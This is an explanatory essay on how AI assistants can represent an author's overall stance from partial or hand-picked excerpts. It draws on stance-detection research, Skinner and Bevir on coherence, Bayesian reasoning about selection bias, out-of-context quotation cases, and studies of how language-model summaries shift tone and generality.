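# How AI assistants should represent an author's overall stance from partial evidence

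## What an overall stance is, and when an author has one

AI assistants often have to say what a writer thinks after seeing only part of the writer's work. Suppose an economist has published 50 essays on a city's congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Forty support the charge and ten criticise it. A user pastes three of the critical essays into a chat and asks the assistant where the economist stands.

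The user has supplied three essays and asked about the economist who wrote them. An assistant could summarise the essays accurately, reporting that the economist thinks the price too high and the exemptions badly drawn, and still mislead the user by adding that the economist opposes the charge. That addition is a claim about the economist's overall view, and the 47 essays the assistant has not seen are also evidence about that view.

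### Stance and target

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes automatic stance detection as determining from a text whether its author is in favour of, against or neutral towards a target, which may be a person, an organisation, a policy, a movement or a product. A *stance* is a person's position for, against or neutral towards a stated *target*. An author's *body of work* is everything they have written or said that bears on the target, and an *excerpt* is any part of it that the assistant sees. The *overall stance* is the position that the body of work supports as a whole, including its conditions and its changes over time. For the economist, that is probably support for the charge, qualified by the objections in the ten critical essays.

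A stance can't be stated until its target is fixed. In one tweet from the 2016 collection, the author protests that pregnant women are more than walking incubators. The author is in favour if the target is the legalisation of abortion, and against if the target is the pro-life movement. Similarly, the economist may back the congestion charge and oppose its price. If all three pasted essays deal with the price, they don't answer the user's question, and an assistant that reads opposition to the price as opposition to the charge has confused the two targets.

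People also reveal a stance on one thing by talking about another. Someone who tweets that Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up probably does not favour Donald Trump. Such inferences are harder to get right. Mohammad and colleagues measured their classifier by F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when more of the assigned labels are correct and fewer cases that deserve a label are missed. It averaged 62.5 on tweets about the target and 37.9 on tweets about something else. The classifier was simple by present standards, so the difference between the two scores matters more than how high either one is.

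### What a stance is easily confused with

Stance is most often confused with tone. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, give the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet with a neutral tone and a clearly hostile stance, and another that is negative about Hillary Clinton but still supports her.

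Such cases are not rare. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, compared tone with stance in two collections of tweets on contested topics, one of about 4,000 and one of about 6,300. Among the tweets that supported their target, over 56% in the first collection and 54% in the second used negative language. One supporter of action on climate change called climate change the biggest terror threat in the world. Tweets are often angry and an economist's essays may be milder, so the percentages will not carry over, but they are enough to reject the rule that negative language means opposition.

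Mohammad and colleagues estimated the best a system could do at predicting stance from tone alone. Their hypothetical system was given the correct tone of every tweet and, for each target, used whichever mapping from tone to stance worked best. It scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.3 for an ordinary classifier that used the words of the tweets.

Reporting a view differs from holding it. A careful essay in favour of a congestion charge may spend pages on shopkeepers' objections to it. The annotators of the 2016 tweets had instructions to count a tweet as favourable if it echoed someone else's favourable view, even where they could not infer the tweeter's own. That shortcut is tolerable for retweets but bad for essays. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, separate the two sentence by sentence. To test whether language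 models answer differently when a user asks for expert opinion and when a user asks for the model's own position, they had two other models sort each sentence of the answers into one of two classes. The first was for sentences that stated facts or reported other people's views, and the second was for sentences that expressed the speaker's own judgement, hedged or not. They left out sentences on which the two judges disagreed. The same sorting would exclude the shopkeepers' objections from a count of the economist's criticisms.

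Writers also argue for positions they do not hold. A lawyer does it for a client, and a newspaper might ask the economist to write "the case against" for a debate page. Daniel Defoe wrote out the arguments against tolerating religious dissent in order to ridicule them, so a reader who took his words at face value would get his stance backwards. Bevir (1997), in *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, uses this parody to separate what an author is doing with a text from what the author believes.

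Finally, a motive is someone's reason for speaking up, and it can't be inferred from their position. The economist might attack the price because a high one could turn voters against the whole scheme, or because a taxi firm paid for the research. Neither motive would settle whether the economist supports the charge. If an assistant says the economist "really wants the charge gone", it is making a claim about private aims that three essays on pricing are unlikely to support.

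### Where the assistant's evidence comes from

The most visible evidence in the economist's case is the essays the user chose to paste. The assistant seldom knows the *selection process* behind them. The user may have found them by chance or through a search engine, or picked them to make the economist look like an opponent.

An assistant with access to the web or a document store can also use *retrieval*, which means fetching further passages for the model to read before it answers. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of posts on the social network Bluesky, uses retrieval to label each user's stance towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. To find the best language model for the labelling, the researchers first had three experts read the posts of a smaller validation group of users and label each user's stance. They then gave several models the five posts by each of these users that most supported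 a candidate and the five that most opposed that candidate, and asked for a stance, an explanation and three posts as evidence. This method ensures that the model gets posts from both sides, but it hides their proportions. For the economist, it would return five essays for the charge and five against, so a four-to-one record would look like an even split.

Models identify an author's stance more accurately when they have more of the author's writing. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026), researchers gave models a summary of each user's past posts alongside the post being classified, and accuracy at naming the user's political side rose by between 17.5% and 38.5%, depending on the model. Choosing posts with a strong political signal helped more than adding more posts, and gains diminished after 10 to 20 posts. The best combination,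 which used the now outdated model Grok-2, was still wrong in about one case in four.

Another source is *model memory*, which is what the model learned about the person in training. It can supply background that an excerpt leaves out. Song and colleagues count such knowledge as an advantage in reading opinions, but warn that a model may make up facts to justify its reading. Model memory is also weak on dates. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* points out that nothing in a model's basic training encodes a sense of time and that most of the text it learns from is recent. The model may therefore not distinguish what the economist wrote before the charge began from what they wrote after it. If the economist is obscure, the model may have learned hardly anything about them. The user cannot tell which of these sources the assistant used unless the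 assistant says so.

### Whether there is one position to find

All of this assumes that the economist has a position. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, attacked that assumption in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), an essay on how scholars read the classics. He argued that readers expect every great writer to have held a doctrine on every great topic, so they build one from stray remarks. For example, the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua made some comments, borrowed from Aristotle, about a ruler's executive role. Modern scholars debated whether he held a doctrine of the separation of powers, though the argument that led to that doctrine appeared only about two centuries after his death.

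Skinner was equally critical of readers who explain contradictions away. When two passages clash, these readers look for a deeper theory that reconciles them and do not consider that the contradiction may be real. John Locke, for example, defended a markedly authoritarian position as a young man. Scholars who know this still call him a liberal, although that label describes at best the views he held in his fifties, which he would have rejected in his thirties. Skinner wanted readers to ask instead what the author was trying to do with the text at the time of writing, for the audience it addressed.

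The same objection applies to assistants. If the user asks whether the economist favours charging drivers by the mile, and none of the 50 essays discusses it, a model can still assemble an answer from remarks about fairness and traffic. The economist is then credited with a doctrine, as Marsilius was. Inference Magazine describes a small trial in which the writer asked several AI systems to explain a Viking's reasons for going to sea as a Viking might have understood them, and they answered with Romantic ideas about nature. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the fault Skinner described, which is interpreting someone else's thought through present-day ideas.

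Bevir replies that readers have to presume coherence, and that Skinner mistook this presumption for an expectation. An expectation is a forecast from experience, while a presumption is a rule for reading. The reader starts by supposing that what a person says is consistent, and gives that up if the texts can't be read that way. Bevir argues that the rule is necessary because to assert something is to deny the contrary, so a reader who presumed no consistency at all could not attach meaning to anyone's sentences. The rule also applies to beliefs held at different times. Someone who wants chocolate one day and not the next needs no reason for the change, but someone who stops believing that chocolate is bad for the teeth has decided that the old belief was wrong, and that calls for a reason. Bevir thinks Skinner wrongly applied to beliefs the looser standard that suits intentions. An author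 may intend quite different things in different books, yet a reader can still ask how the beliefs in them fit together.

The two are closer than they sound, since Bevir accepts that authors contradict themselves, grants that some of Skinner's examples deserve the criticism, and calls the difference in historical practice one of degree. They disagree mainly about what a reader may add. If someone believes that human flourishing requires social stability and that anarchism always destroys it, Bevir would let a historian conclude that this person thinks anarchism is bad, even if they never wrote so. A historian can defend that inference over several pages, but an assistant that makes it in half a sentence presents its own deduction as the author's opinion. For an assistant, the presumption seems safest as a reason to look for a connection between statements (complaints about the price fit easily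 with support for the charge) and least safe as permission to attribute views the author never stated.

Bevir's argument is also limited by his own concession that desires, unlike beliefs, can conflict without anyone being irrational. Support for a policy is partly a belief about what the policy does and partly a desire about what the city should be like. The economist may want both empty roads and cheap journeys for low-paid workers, and give more weight to one in March and the other in June. There need not be an underlying theory that reconciles the two essays.

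Even Skinner's best example, Locke, is open to dispute. Numao (2008), in *The Coherence of John Locke's Moral, Political and Religious Thought*, reads Locke's thought as a whole and disputes the view that it is incoherent. *Authority and Freedom in the Interpretation of Locke's Political Theory* (2011) traces the customary split between an authoritarian and a liberal Locke to an inherited assumption that authority and freedom are opposites. A reader without that assumption might see less of a conversion. Whether an author changed sides can depend, like stance itself, on how the reader describes the target.

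### Changes of mind, indecision and criticism from within

The dates of an author's essays can overturn the conclusion drawn from counting them. If the economist's ten critical essays all came out before the charge began and the forty supporting ones after, the economist is a former sceptic who now supports it. If the ten critical essays are the latest ten, the economist may now be an opponent, even though most of the essays support the charge. An accurate answer in either case includes a date. Skinner would refuse to merge the early and late views, and Bevir would ask why the economist changed position. That reason is often the most useful thing to tell the user.

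Authors can make their past views look more consistent than they were. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised Skinner's readiness to change his mind, but noted that he had revised virtually every chapter of his collected essays, *Visions of Politics*, to match his latest views. The reviewer found it ironic that a critic of imposed coherence would impose it on his own work. In 1946, George Orwell declared that every line of serious work he had written since 1936 was "against totalitarianism and for democratic Socialism, as I understand it". Peter Sedgwick objects that this makes Orwell's views over the decade look continuous, when the commitments of *The Road to Wigan Pier* and *Homage to Catalonia* plainly differ. An author's own summary is about the best evidence of what they think when they write it, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought ten years earlier.

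An undecided author is easy to confuse with one whose view does not show. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to mark a tweet as neutral only if something in it suggested neutrality, because a lack of evidence for either side doesn't show what the person thinks. Under 1% of the tweets were marked neutral. The researchers then merged these with the tweets that gave no clue, so the published label "neither" covers both undecided people and people whose views are unknown. Writing about a subject also doesn't mean that an author has taken a side. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of roughly 800 Reddit posts about data centres, 57% of the posts took no stance. The 31% that were against data centres drew about eight and a half times as many comments as the 12% in favour, so anyone who judged by the comments would have missed the largest group.

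If the economist writes "I have not made up my mind", the assistant should report that position. If the three essays leave the matter open, the assistant should practice *abstention*, which means declining to name an overall stance because the evidence does not settle it. An assistant with only the essays can often say that they do not settle the matter, but not that the economist is undecided.

An author's overall stance is hardest to represent when they support a policy but write mostly about its faults. According to *Orwell and the British Left*, Orwell was an avowed socialist from 1937 onwards and canvassed for the Labour Party in 1945. He also filled part of *The Road to Wigan Pier* with abuse of other middle-class socialists, among them "vegetarians with wilting beards". In its foreword, the Left Book Club praised the book's "burning indignation against poverty and oppression" but still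 felt the need to put some further considerations to its members. A reader who saw only the abusive passages would think Orwell opposed socialism. The introduction to a popular American edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* made that mistake easier by quoting him as "against totalitarianism" and cutting the words about democratic socialism that came next.

If the economist's numbers were reversed, to 40 critical essays and 10 supporting ones, the economist could still be a supporter in the way Orwell was. The count wouldn't show this, but what the economist asks for in the critical essays might. Complaining that the price is too high, or that night-shift nurses should not have to pay, is asking for a better charge and assumes there will be one, while calling for the cameras to be taken down is asking for no charge at all. Even three critical essays can contain a sentence of that kind, and the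 user would learn more from it about where the economist stands than from the number of essays on either side.

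## What excerpts can show about the whole

The three pasted essays are strong evidence that the economist opposes the charge if they are a random sample of the economist's work, but hardly evidence at all if the user searched that work for criticism. The essays read the same in both cases, so an assistant can't tell how they were chosen by reading them more closely.

### The same passages under different selection processes

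Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Its odds form is the convenient one here:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Suppose that supporters of the charge write 80% supportive passages and 20% critical ones, that opponents do the reverse, and that the economist is equally likely beforehand to be either. The odds of "opponent" against "supporter" then start at 1 to 1. (The example ignores undecided authors to keep the sums short.)

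Suppose the user drew the passages independently and at random. The probability that a passage is critical is 0.8 if the economist is an opponent and 0.2 if the economist is a supporter, a ratio of 4. Three critical passages give a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds are now 64 to 1 for "opponent", which is a probability of 64 ÷ 65, or 98.5%.

Suppose someone searched an author's large body of work for criticism. The search would find three critical passages whether the author was an opponent or a supporter, since a fifth of a supporter's work is critical. The probability of the evidence is 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of "opponent" stays at 50%.

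The assistant may not know how the passages were chosen. If there is an even chance that someone picked them for their criticism, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis is the average of the two cases. For an opponent, it is half of 0.512 (0.8 cubed) plus half of 1, or 0.756. For a supporter, it is half of 0.008 (0.2 cubed) plus half of 1, or 0.504. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds that the author is an opponent are 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

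The economist is in fact a supporter. An assistant that treated the essays as a random sample would be 98.5% sure of something false because of that assumption, not because of an arithmetic error. Even slight doubt about the assumption changes the answer. A one-in-twenty chance that someone picked the passages lowers the 98.5% to about 90%, and a one-in-five chance lowers it to 75%.

More passages of the same kind do not help. If the user pasted ten critical essays instead of three, and we again started from an even chance that someone had picked them for being critical, the probability that the economist is an opponent would fall from 60% to about 53%. Ten unselected passages would rarely all be critical, even from an opponent, so someone most likely picked them, and passages picked for being critical are not evidence of the author's side. The economist has written exactly ten critical essays,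 so a user could paste all ten without including a supportive one.

Plain unreliability is easier to deal with, because more evidence can overcome it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models play a game with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. The model sees one chip, hears from another participant what colour they drew, and judges which urn the chips came from. If each urn holds 80% of its main colour, a red chip that the model sees for itself favours the red urn by 4 to 1. A red chip reported by someone who tells the truth 80% of the time favours the red urn by 0.68 to 0.32, or about 2.1 to 1. Ten such reports, if their errors are independent, together favour it by about 1,900 to 1. Ten genuine but hand-picked essays pasted by a user prove far less than those ten reports.

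The example assumes that the essays are independent and that the starting odds are even, but either assumption may be wrong. If all three essays make the same complaint about the same price rise, they are closer to a single passage, and a ratio of 4 gives a probability of only 80%. Hand-picked passages don't change the starting probability, which need not be 50%. If four in five transport economists favour congestion charges, the chance that this one is an opponent is still 20% after three hand-picked criticisms.

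### What a selected excerpt still proves

If the essays are genuine and complete, even one of them, however the user found it, is enough to show that the economist has criticised the charge. The essays do not show how often the economist criticises it, or whether the criticism outweighs the support.

The standard tools for detecting stance have the same limit. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, says that the method identifies the stance a document expresses, and that missing context makes a document more ambiguous. A classifier could therefore label all three essays correctly without showing their author's overall stance.

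What selected excerpts lack can also be informative. If a user looked for the most damaging thing the economist ever wrote and found only complaints about exemptions, that is some evidence that nothing more damaging exists. How strong the evidence is depends on how thorough the search was, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

Bayes' rule also explains why one explicit summary of an author's view can outweigh many fragments. Selecting for criticism removes the three essays' value as evidence because supporters and opponents both write passages like them. Selection matters much less for a passage that only one kind of author is likely to have written. Suppose nine in ten supporters have written somewhere that on balance they would keep the charge, but only one in fifty opponents has. Finding such a sentence then favours "supporter" by 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1, even if the user went looking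 for it. The three critical essays, which have an even chance of having come from a search for criticism, reduce this to odds of 30 to 1 that the economist is a supporter.

Those figures are invented, but there is reason to expect a large ratio. A reader who adds up fragments has to guess how much each one matters to the author. When authors sum up their own views, they have already weighed the points, knowing the whole body of work and any private reservations. A summing-up is still an excerpt, though, so an assistant should check its date, what it refers to, and how the sentence ends. For example, "on balance I would keep the charge" might continue "if the council halves the price".

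### Authors select too

The 80% and 20% in the example are assumptions about how people write, and people often write about points on which they disagree. A supporter of the charge has little reason to publish another essay saying that it works, and more reason to publish when the council sets the price badly. If supporters wrote critical passages half the time, each critical passage would favour "opponent" by only 0.8 to 0.5, and three drawn at random would give odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that the writer is an opponent. If supporters criticised the charge as often as opponents did, counting critical passages would not help distinguish the two.

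Authors can also select what makes them look good. Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, told Tri States Public Radio (2023) that people on social media mostly post their awards and good times and leave out their failures. He called this an everyday kind of cherry-picking that isn't always strategic. An economist known for championing the charge might likewise leave some doubts about it out of published work.

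Reading all 50 essays would eliminate the user's selection but not the author's. The count of 40 to 10 would then be exact, but it would cover only what the economist chose to publish, and perhaps what editors asked for. To infer an overall stance from it, a reader needs some idea of why the economist wrote each piece. The inference is easy if the supportive essays defend the charge itself and the critical ones deal with its price, but harder if the economist wrote most of the supportive essays for the city's transport department.

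### Words cut from their surroundings

A user who pastes three complete essays leaves out the other 47. *Quotation out of context* leaves out part of the same text, so the quoted words are accurate but the surrounding text that changes their meaning is missing. The Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* acknowledges that, in a sense, all quotation removes context. This becomes a fault when it changes the meaning, which is more likely with shorter passages because their meaning depends more on context.

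One well-documented victim is Shirley Sherrod, a black official who ran rural development in Georgia for the US Department of Agriculture. In July 2010 the conservative publisher Andrew Breitbart released a video clip of a speech she had given at an awards dinner of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The clip was two minutes and 38 seconds long (Associated Press, 2010). In it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shirley Sherrod*, she said she had not given a white farmer who asked for help "the full force of what I could do". The department forced her to resign on the day the clip appeared.

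The events Sherrod described had happened 24 years earlier, when she worked at a farmers' aid group (WBUR, 2010). In the full speech, she talked about racial reconciliation and what she had learned after first hesitating to help the farmer save his home, according to MPR News' *Ousted USDA employee Sherrod plans to sue blogger* (2010). Within two days, the agriculture secretary had apologised and offered her a new job. The NAACP complained that Fox News and Breitbart had "snookered" it, according to The Scholar & Feminist Online.

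The clip contained her real words, and an accurate summary of it would have described a speaker admitting that she had held back help because of a farmer's race. The clip left out that she made this admission to explain why she had come to think differently. An assistant that receives only the confession from such a speech can report it, but has no basis for describing the speaker's present attitude.

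Cutting a text can also change what its words seem to describe. An advertisement for the 1995 film *Se7en* quoted the phrase "a small masterpiece" from a critic who gave the film a B minus and had applied the phrase only to the opening credits. Other cuts make a speaker seem to hold someone else's opinion. Collections of quotations attribute "To hell with the news" to the newspaper editor Ben Bradlee, but The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* traces the words to a conference at which he was warning what would happen if journalists took that attitude.

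McGlone reported in the *Journal of Communication* in 2005 that a quotation taken out of context can keep influencing what people think of the speaker even after they have seen the original passage. If AI answers have the same effect, a user who is told that the economist is an opponent may keep that impression even if the assistant corrects itself two messages later. It is better for the assistant to look for the full text before answering.

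Software can help with that check, but only when it has the full text. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) introduced a system that compares quotations in a headline with those in the article to look for headline quotations that distort what the speaker meant. An assistant that has only a headline or a pasted fragment can't make that comparison, but it can still notice warning signs, such as an ellipsis, a quotation that starts in mid-sentence or a story about the distant past with no conclusion.

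### When someone else chose the side

Readers sometimes have the context they need but give it too little weight. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. Some readers learned that the exam question required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, some that it required criticism, and the rest that it let the writer choose a side. They all then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

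Readers scored writers assigned to defend Castro 21 points above writers assigned to criticise him. The two scores would have been about the same if readers had ignored the content of the essays. The researchers suspected that some students had missed the instructions, so they ran a second experiment, in which they used a debate speech and told 97 students aloud whether the team's adviser had assigned the side. The results were similar.

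| | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, free choice | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, assigned side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, free choice | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech, assigned side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Knowing that someone had assigned the side roughly halved the effect of the text. The readers had understood the instructions, since those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. These readers also disagreed with one another far more than the other groups did, because some discounted the speech almost entirely and others took it nearly at face value. A third experiment, with recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, gave the same basic result even though the speakers had received a list of ready-made arguments.

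This is not clearly an error. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses Bayes' rule to work out when an assigned essay carries no information about its author's views. Whoever assigned the side must have done so without regard to those views, and the pressure to comply must work equally well on authors of every opinion. Otherwise the essay is some evidence, because a reluctant author will probably write a weaker one. In Jennings's model, an author aims for a point between their own attitude and the assigned position. On a scale where 0 is neutral, an author at −2 who has to argue for +2 under moderate pressure will produce an essay at about 0. An author who already agrees will produce one at +2, so a wholehearted essay suggests that its author agrees with it.

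With plausible settings, Jennings's model reproduces the pattern in the first experiment, so the readers may have reasoned consistently from their beliefs. But those beliefs were probably wrong. Jennings cites studies in which real participants wrote essays to order, and readers judged the writers' attitudes to be closer to the essays than the writers themselves reported. The readers underestimated how well people can argue for a view they do not hold. An assistant that is 98.5% sure about the economist makes a similar mistake, calculating correctly from a false belief about how the text reached it.

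The effect is well established. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychology findings, including a later assigned-essay study, on a pool of 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 held up by the usual test of statistical significance. The assigned-essay result was one of the 15, according to FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online record of replications.

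It is less clear whether language models make the same mistake. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of them. Their attribution test compared how a model explained someone's behaviour when it played the person acting and when it played an observer, but it involved no essays or assigned sides. Newer work looks at how models explain success and failure. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked models why people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities had succeeded or failed, and found that larger models leaned towards causes within the person, such as effort, while smaller ones leaned towards outside causes, such as luck. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) examines how AI agents with different roles in a team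 explain the team's failures.

A model that overrates personal causes might well mistake an assigned argument for a sincere one, but these experiments do not test that. If the economist wrote one of the critical essays as "the case against" for a newspaper's debate page, the assistant should say so and give that essay little weight.

### When nobody has explained the selection

An obvious objection is that an assistant rarely knows how the excerpts were chosen, because users paste text without explaining where they got it, so the calculation seems to require a number that nobody has.

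But an assistant that treats three pasted essays as a random sample is still guessing, because it assumes there is no chance that they were selectively picked. That is an extreme assumption and rarely a realistic one. The assistant can do better without an exact figure. As the chance of selective picking rises from one in five to one in two, the probability of "opponent" falls from 75% to 60%. Throughout that range, the probability is too low for the assistant to tell the user flatly that the economist opposes the charge.

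The assistant can doubt that excerpts are representative without suspecting the user of bad faith. Someone who searches for "problems with the congestion charge" will get critical essays, and so will someone who is writing about its price. The request often contains clues about how the excerpts were chosen. Three essays on one subject from one month look less like a random sample than three from different years, and a user who asks for help exposing an economist probably didn't choose the essays at random. The assistant can also ask how the user found them.

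When the assistant does the searching, it knows what query it used. It can look for support as well as criticism, and it should try to find out how much there is of each, since giving equal space to both would hide the economist's four-to-one record. It should also be wary of its own choices. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study with two detective-style stories, found that models tended to pick out striking, suspicious details and overlook quieter evidence that cleared someone. Two stories are limited evidence, but a search for an economist's views could go wrong in the same way if the assistant picked an angry paragraph about the price and overlooked a dull one in favour of the scheme.

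People make adjustments of this kind all the time. Researchers call this vigilance, which *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes as letting a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives determine how far to change one's mind. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. They can discount the research without knowing exactly how the funder influenced it.

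Suspicion can go too far, however. In the urn game, Arnold and colleagues did not tell the models how reliable the other participant was, and the models could treat the participant's report as worthless by rating its reliability at one half. In one comparison using the same evidence, they did so in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black one. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which they discarded them. Telling an assistant to distrust excerpts could have a similar effect, and the assistant might discard more excerpts from some users than from others.

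Feedback worked better than warnings. When the models played twelve rounds and learned after each one whether the report had been true, the difference in trust between Black and white participants almost disappeared by the last rounds in four of the five setups. An assistant seldom gets such feedback about an author's views, so it has to rely on the excerpts, the request and whatever else it can retrieve. The user's apparent identity is a poor guide to how they chose three essays.

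Even if the assistant does not know how the user chose the essays, it can report that the economist finds the price too high and the exemptions badly drawn, because that is true whether the choice was deliberate or random. It can add, in wording that matches its confidence, that these essays alone do not establish whether the economist opposes the charge. If it can search, it should then look for a passage where the economist says whether the city should keep the charge.

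## How language models get from a passage to a claim about its author

Suppose the economist reports in one of the three pasted essays that the charge, in its first winter, cost many night-shift workers more than they gained from emptier roads. She ends the essay by asking the council to exempt these workers before it extends the charging zone. To answer the user, an assistant has to restate the essay's argument and then make a claim about the economist.

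A model may restate a passage and infer its author's view in the same sentence, but the two steps go wrong in different ways. "Congestion charges hurt low-paid workers" is a bad restatement because the essay was only about one group in one winter. "The economist opposes the charge" is a bad inference because the economist expects the council to extend the zone, asks only for an exemption first, and so presumably wants to keep the charge.

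### Restating the passage

Summaries often change the tone of the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested six models from five families and found that the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. The models, listed in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, include GPT-3.5-turbo and several small open models, all well behind today's best. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested four models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the labels differed in an average of 21.86% of cases.

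Complete reversals were rare. In the earlier version, no model changed more than 2.2% of either collection from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative. Nearly all the changes were into or out of neutral, most commonly from positive to neutral for product reviews.

These figures measure tone, so they bear on stance only indirectly. One reviewer in the collection praised a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers, complained about its storage, and was returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the praise and the decision to return it, but the label went from neutral for the review to negative for the summary. The study counts this as a change, although a reader of the summary would still learn the customer's verdict. Conversely, a summary of the economist's essay could match its tone exactly but omit the request about the zone.

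A distorted summary can affect what readers do. In one study, researchers picked examples with extreme changes of sentiment and showed 70 people either the original product reviews or the summaries. According to UC San Diego, those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Because the researchers chose extreme examples, the gap doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

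The same study checked whether summaries favour the start of a text. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and measured how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as favouring the start if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle by at least 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, most summaries did not favour the start; 10.12% did in the final version and 5.94% in the earlier one. Favouring the start would still matter for the night-shift essay, where the best clue to the economist's overall stance is in the last line.

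Telling a model to be careful did little to help. One prompt told Llama 3 8B that it was an unbiased summariser and should not omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. With this prompt, the share of product review summaries with changed sentiment went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that favoured the start of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. On news interviews, changed sentiment fell slightly, from 21.9% to 21.0%. The team tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every problem.

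A summary can also keep the source's tone but overstate its conclusions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped quantities, for example by turning a result about some patients into a statement about patients in general. They also checked whether the summaries changed findings from the past tense to the present or turned results into recommendations.

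Across all the models, the odds of such a broad conclusion were about twice as high in a summary as in the abstract itself, and the gap was much wider for some newer models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of their summaries had one under three different requests.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
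|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

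The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The researchers judged only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

This study also provides only indirect evidence about stance, because scientific findings are not opinions. But the same small edits could turn the economist's essay into an attack on the charge. Changing "The charge cost many night-shift workers more than they gained" to "the charge hurts night-shift workers" drops the quantity and changes the tense, so a complaint about one winter reads like a standing objection. "The economist criticises the charge", written after reading three essays, broadens in the same way, but generalises about a person.

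### When the restatement moves the position

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft social media posts from short arguments and improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics in all. They instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. The existing posts came from the 2016 tweet collection that Mohammad and colleagues used. For each topic, a set of five classifiers scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the difference between the scores was the shift in stance.

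Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers describe in most detail, moved the posts' positions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though for a few combinations of model and topic the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The main analysis excluded rewritten posts that had switched sides, because users would be unlikely to publish them, so it shows changes in how strongly a post takes its side, not reversals. The results were similar when the researchers included those posts. A request to polish a post also invites stronger wording, which a request for a summary does not. Stronger wording can't fully explain the results, because it alone would push supporters and opponents further apart, whereas the average shift on most topics was towards one side. Classifiers rather than human readers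 scored the posts, which is a more serious limitation when the differences are small.

Part of the shift seems to come from the models' own leanings. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the models for a statement on each topic, the opinions they expressed correlated moderately with the direction of their edits (r = 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). Atheism was again an exception, since the models wrote favourably about it but edited posts against it. An assistant's stated opinion of congestion charges therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will distort someone else's view of them.

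If a model leans in favor of congestion charges, it may describe the three critical essays as less critical than they are. This would partly offset the user's selection, so the answer might be closer to the economist's actual view, but it would describe the essays less accurately. The same model would also make someone who really opposes the charges sound milder.

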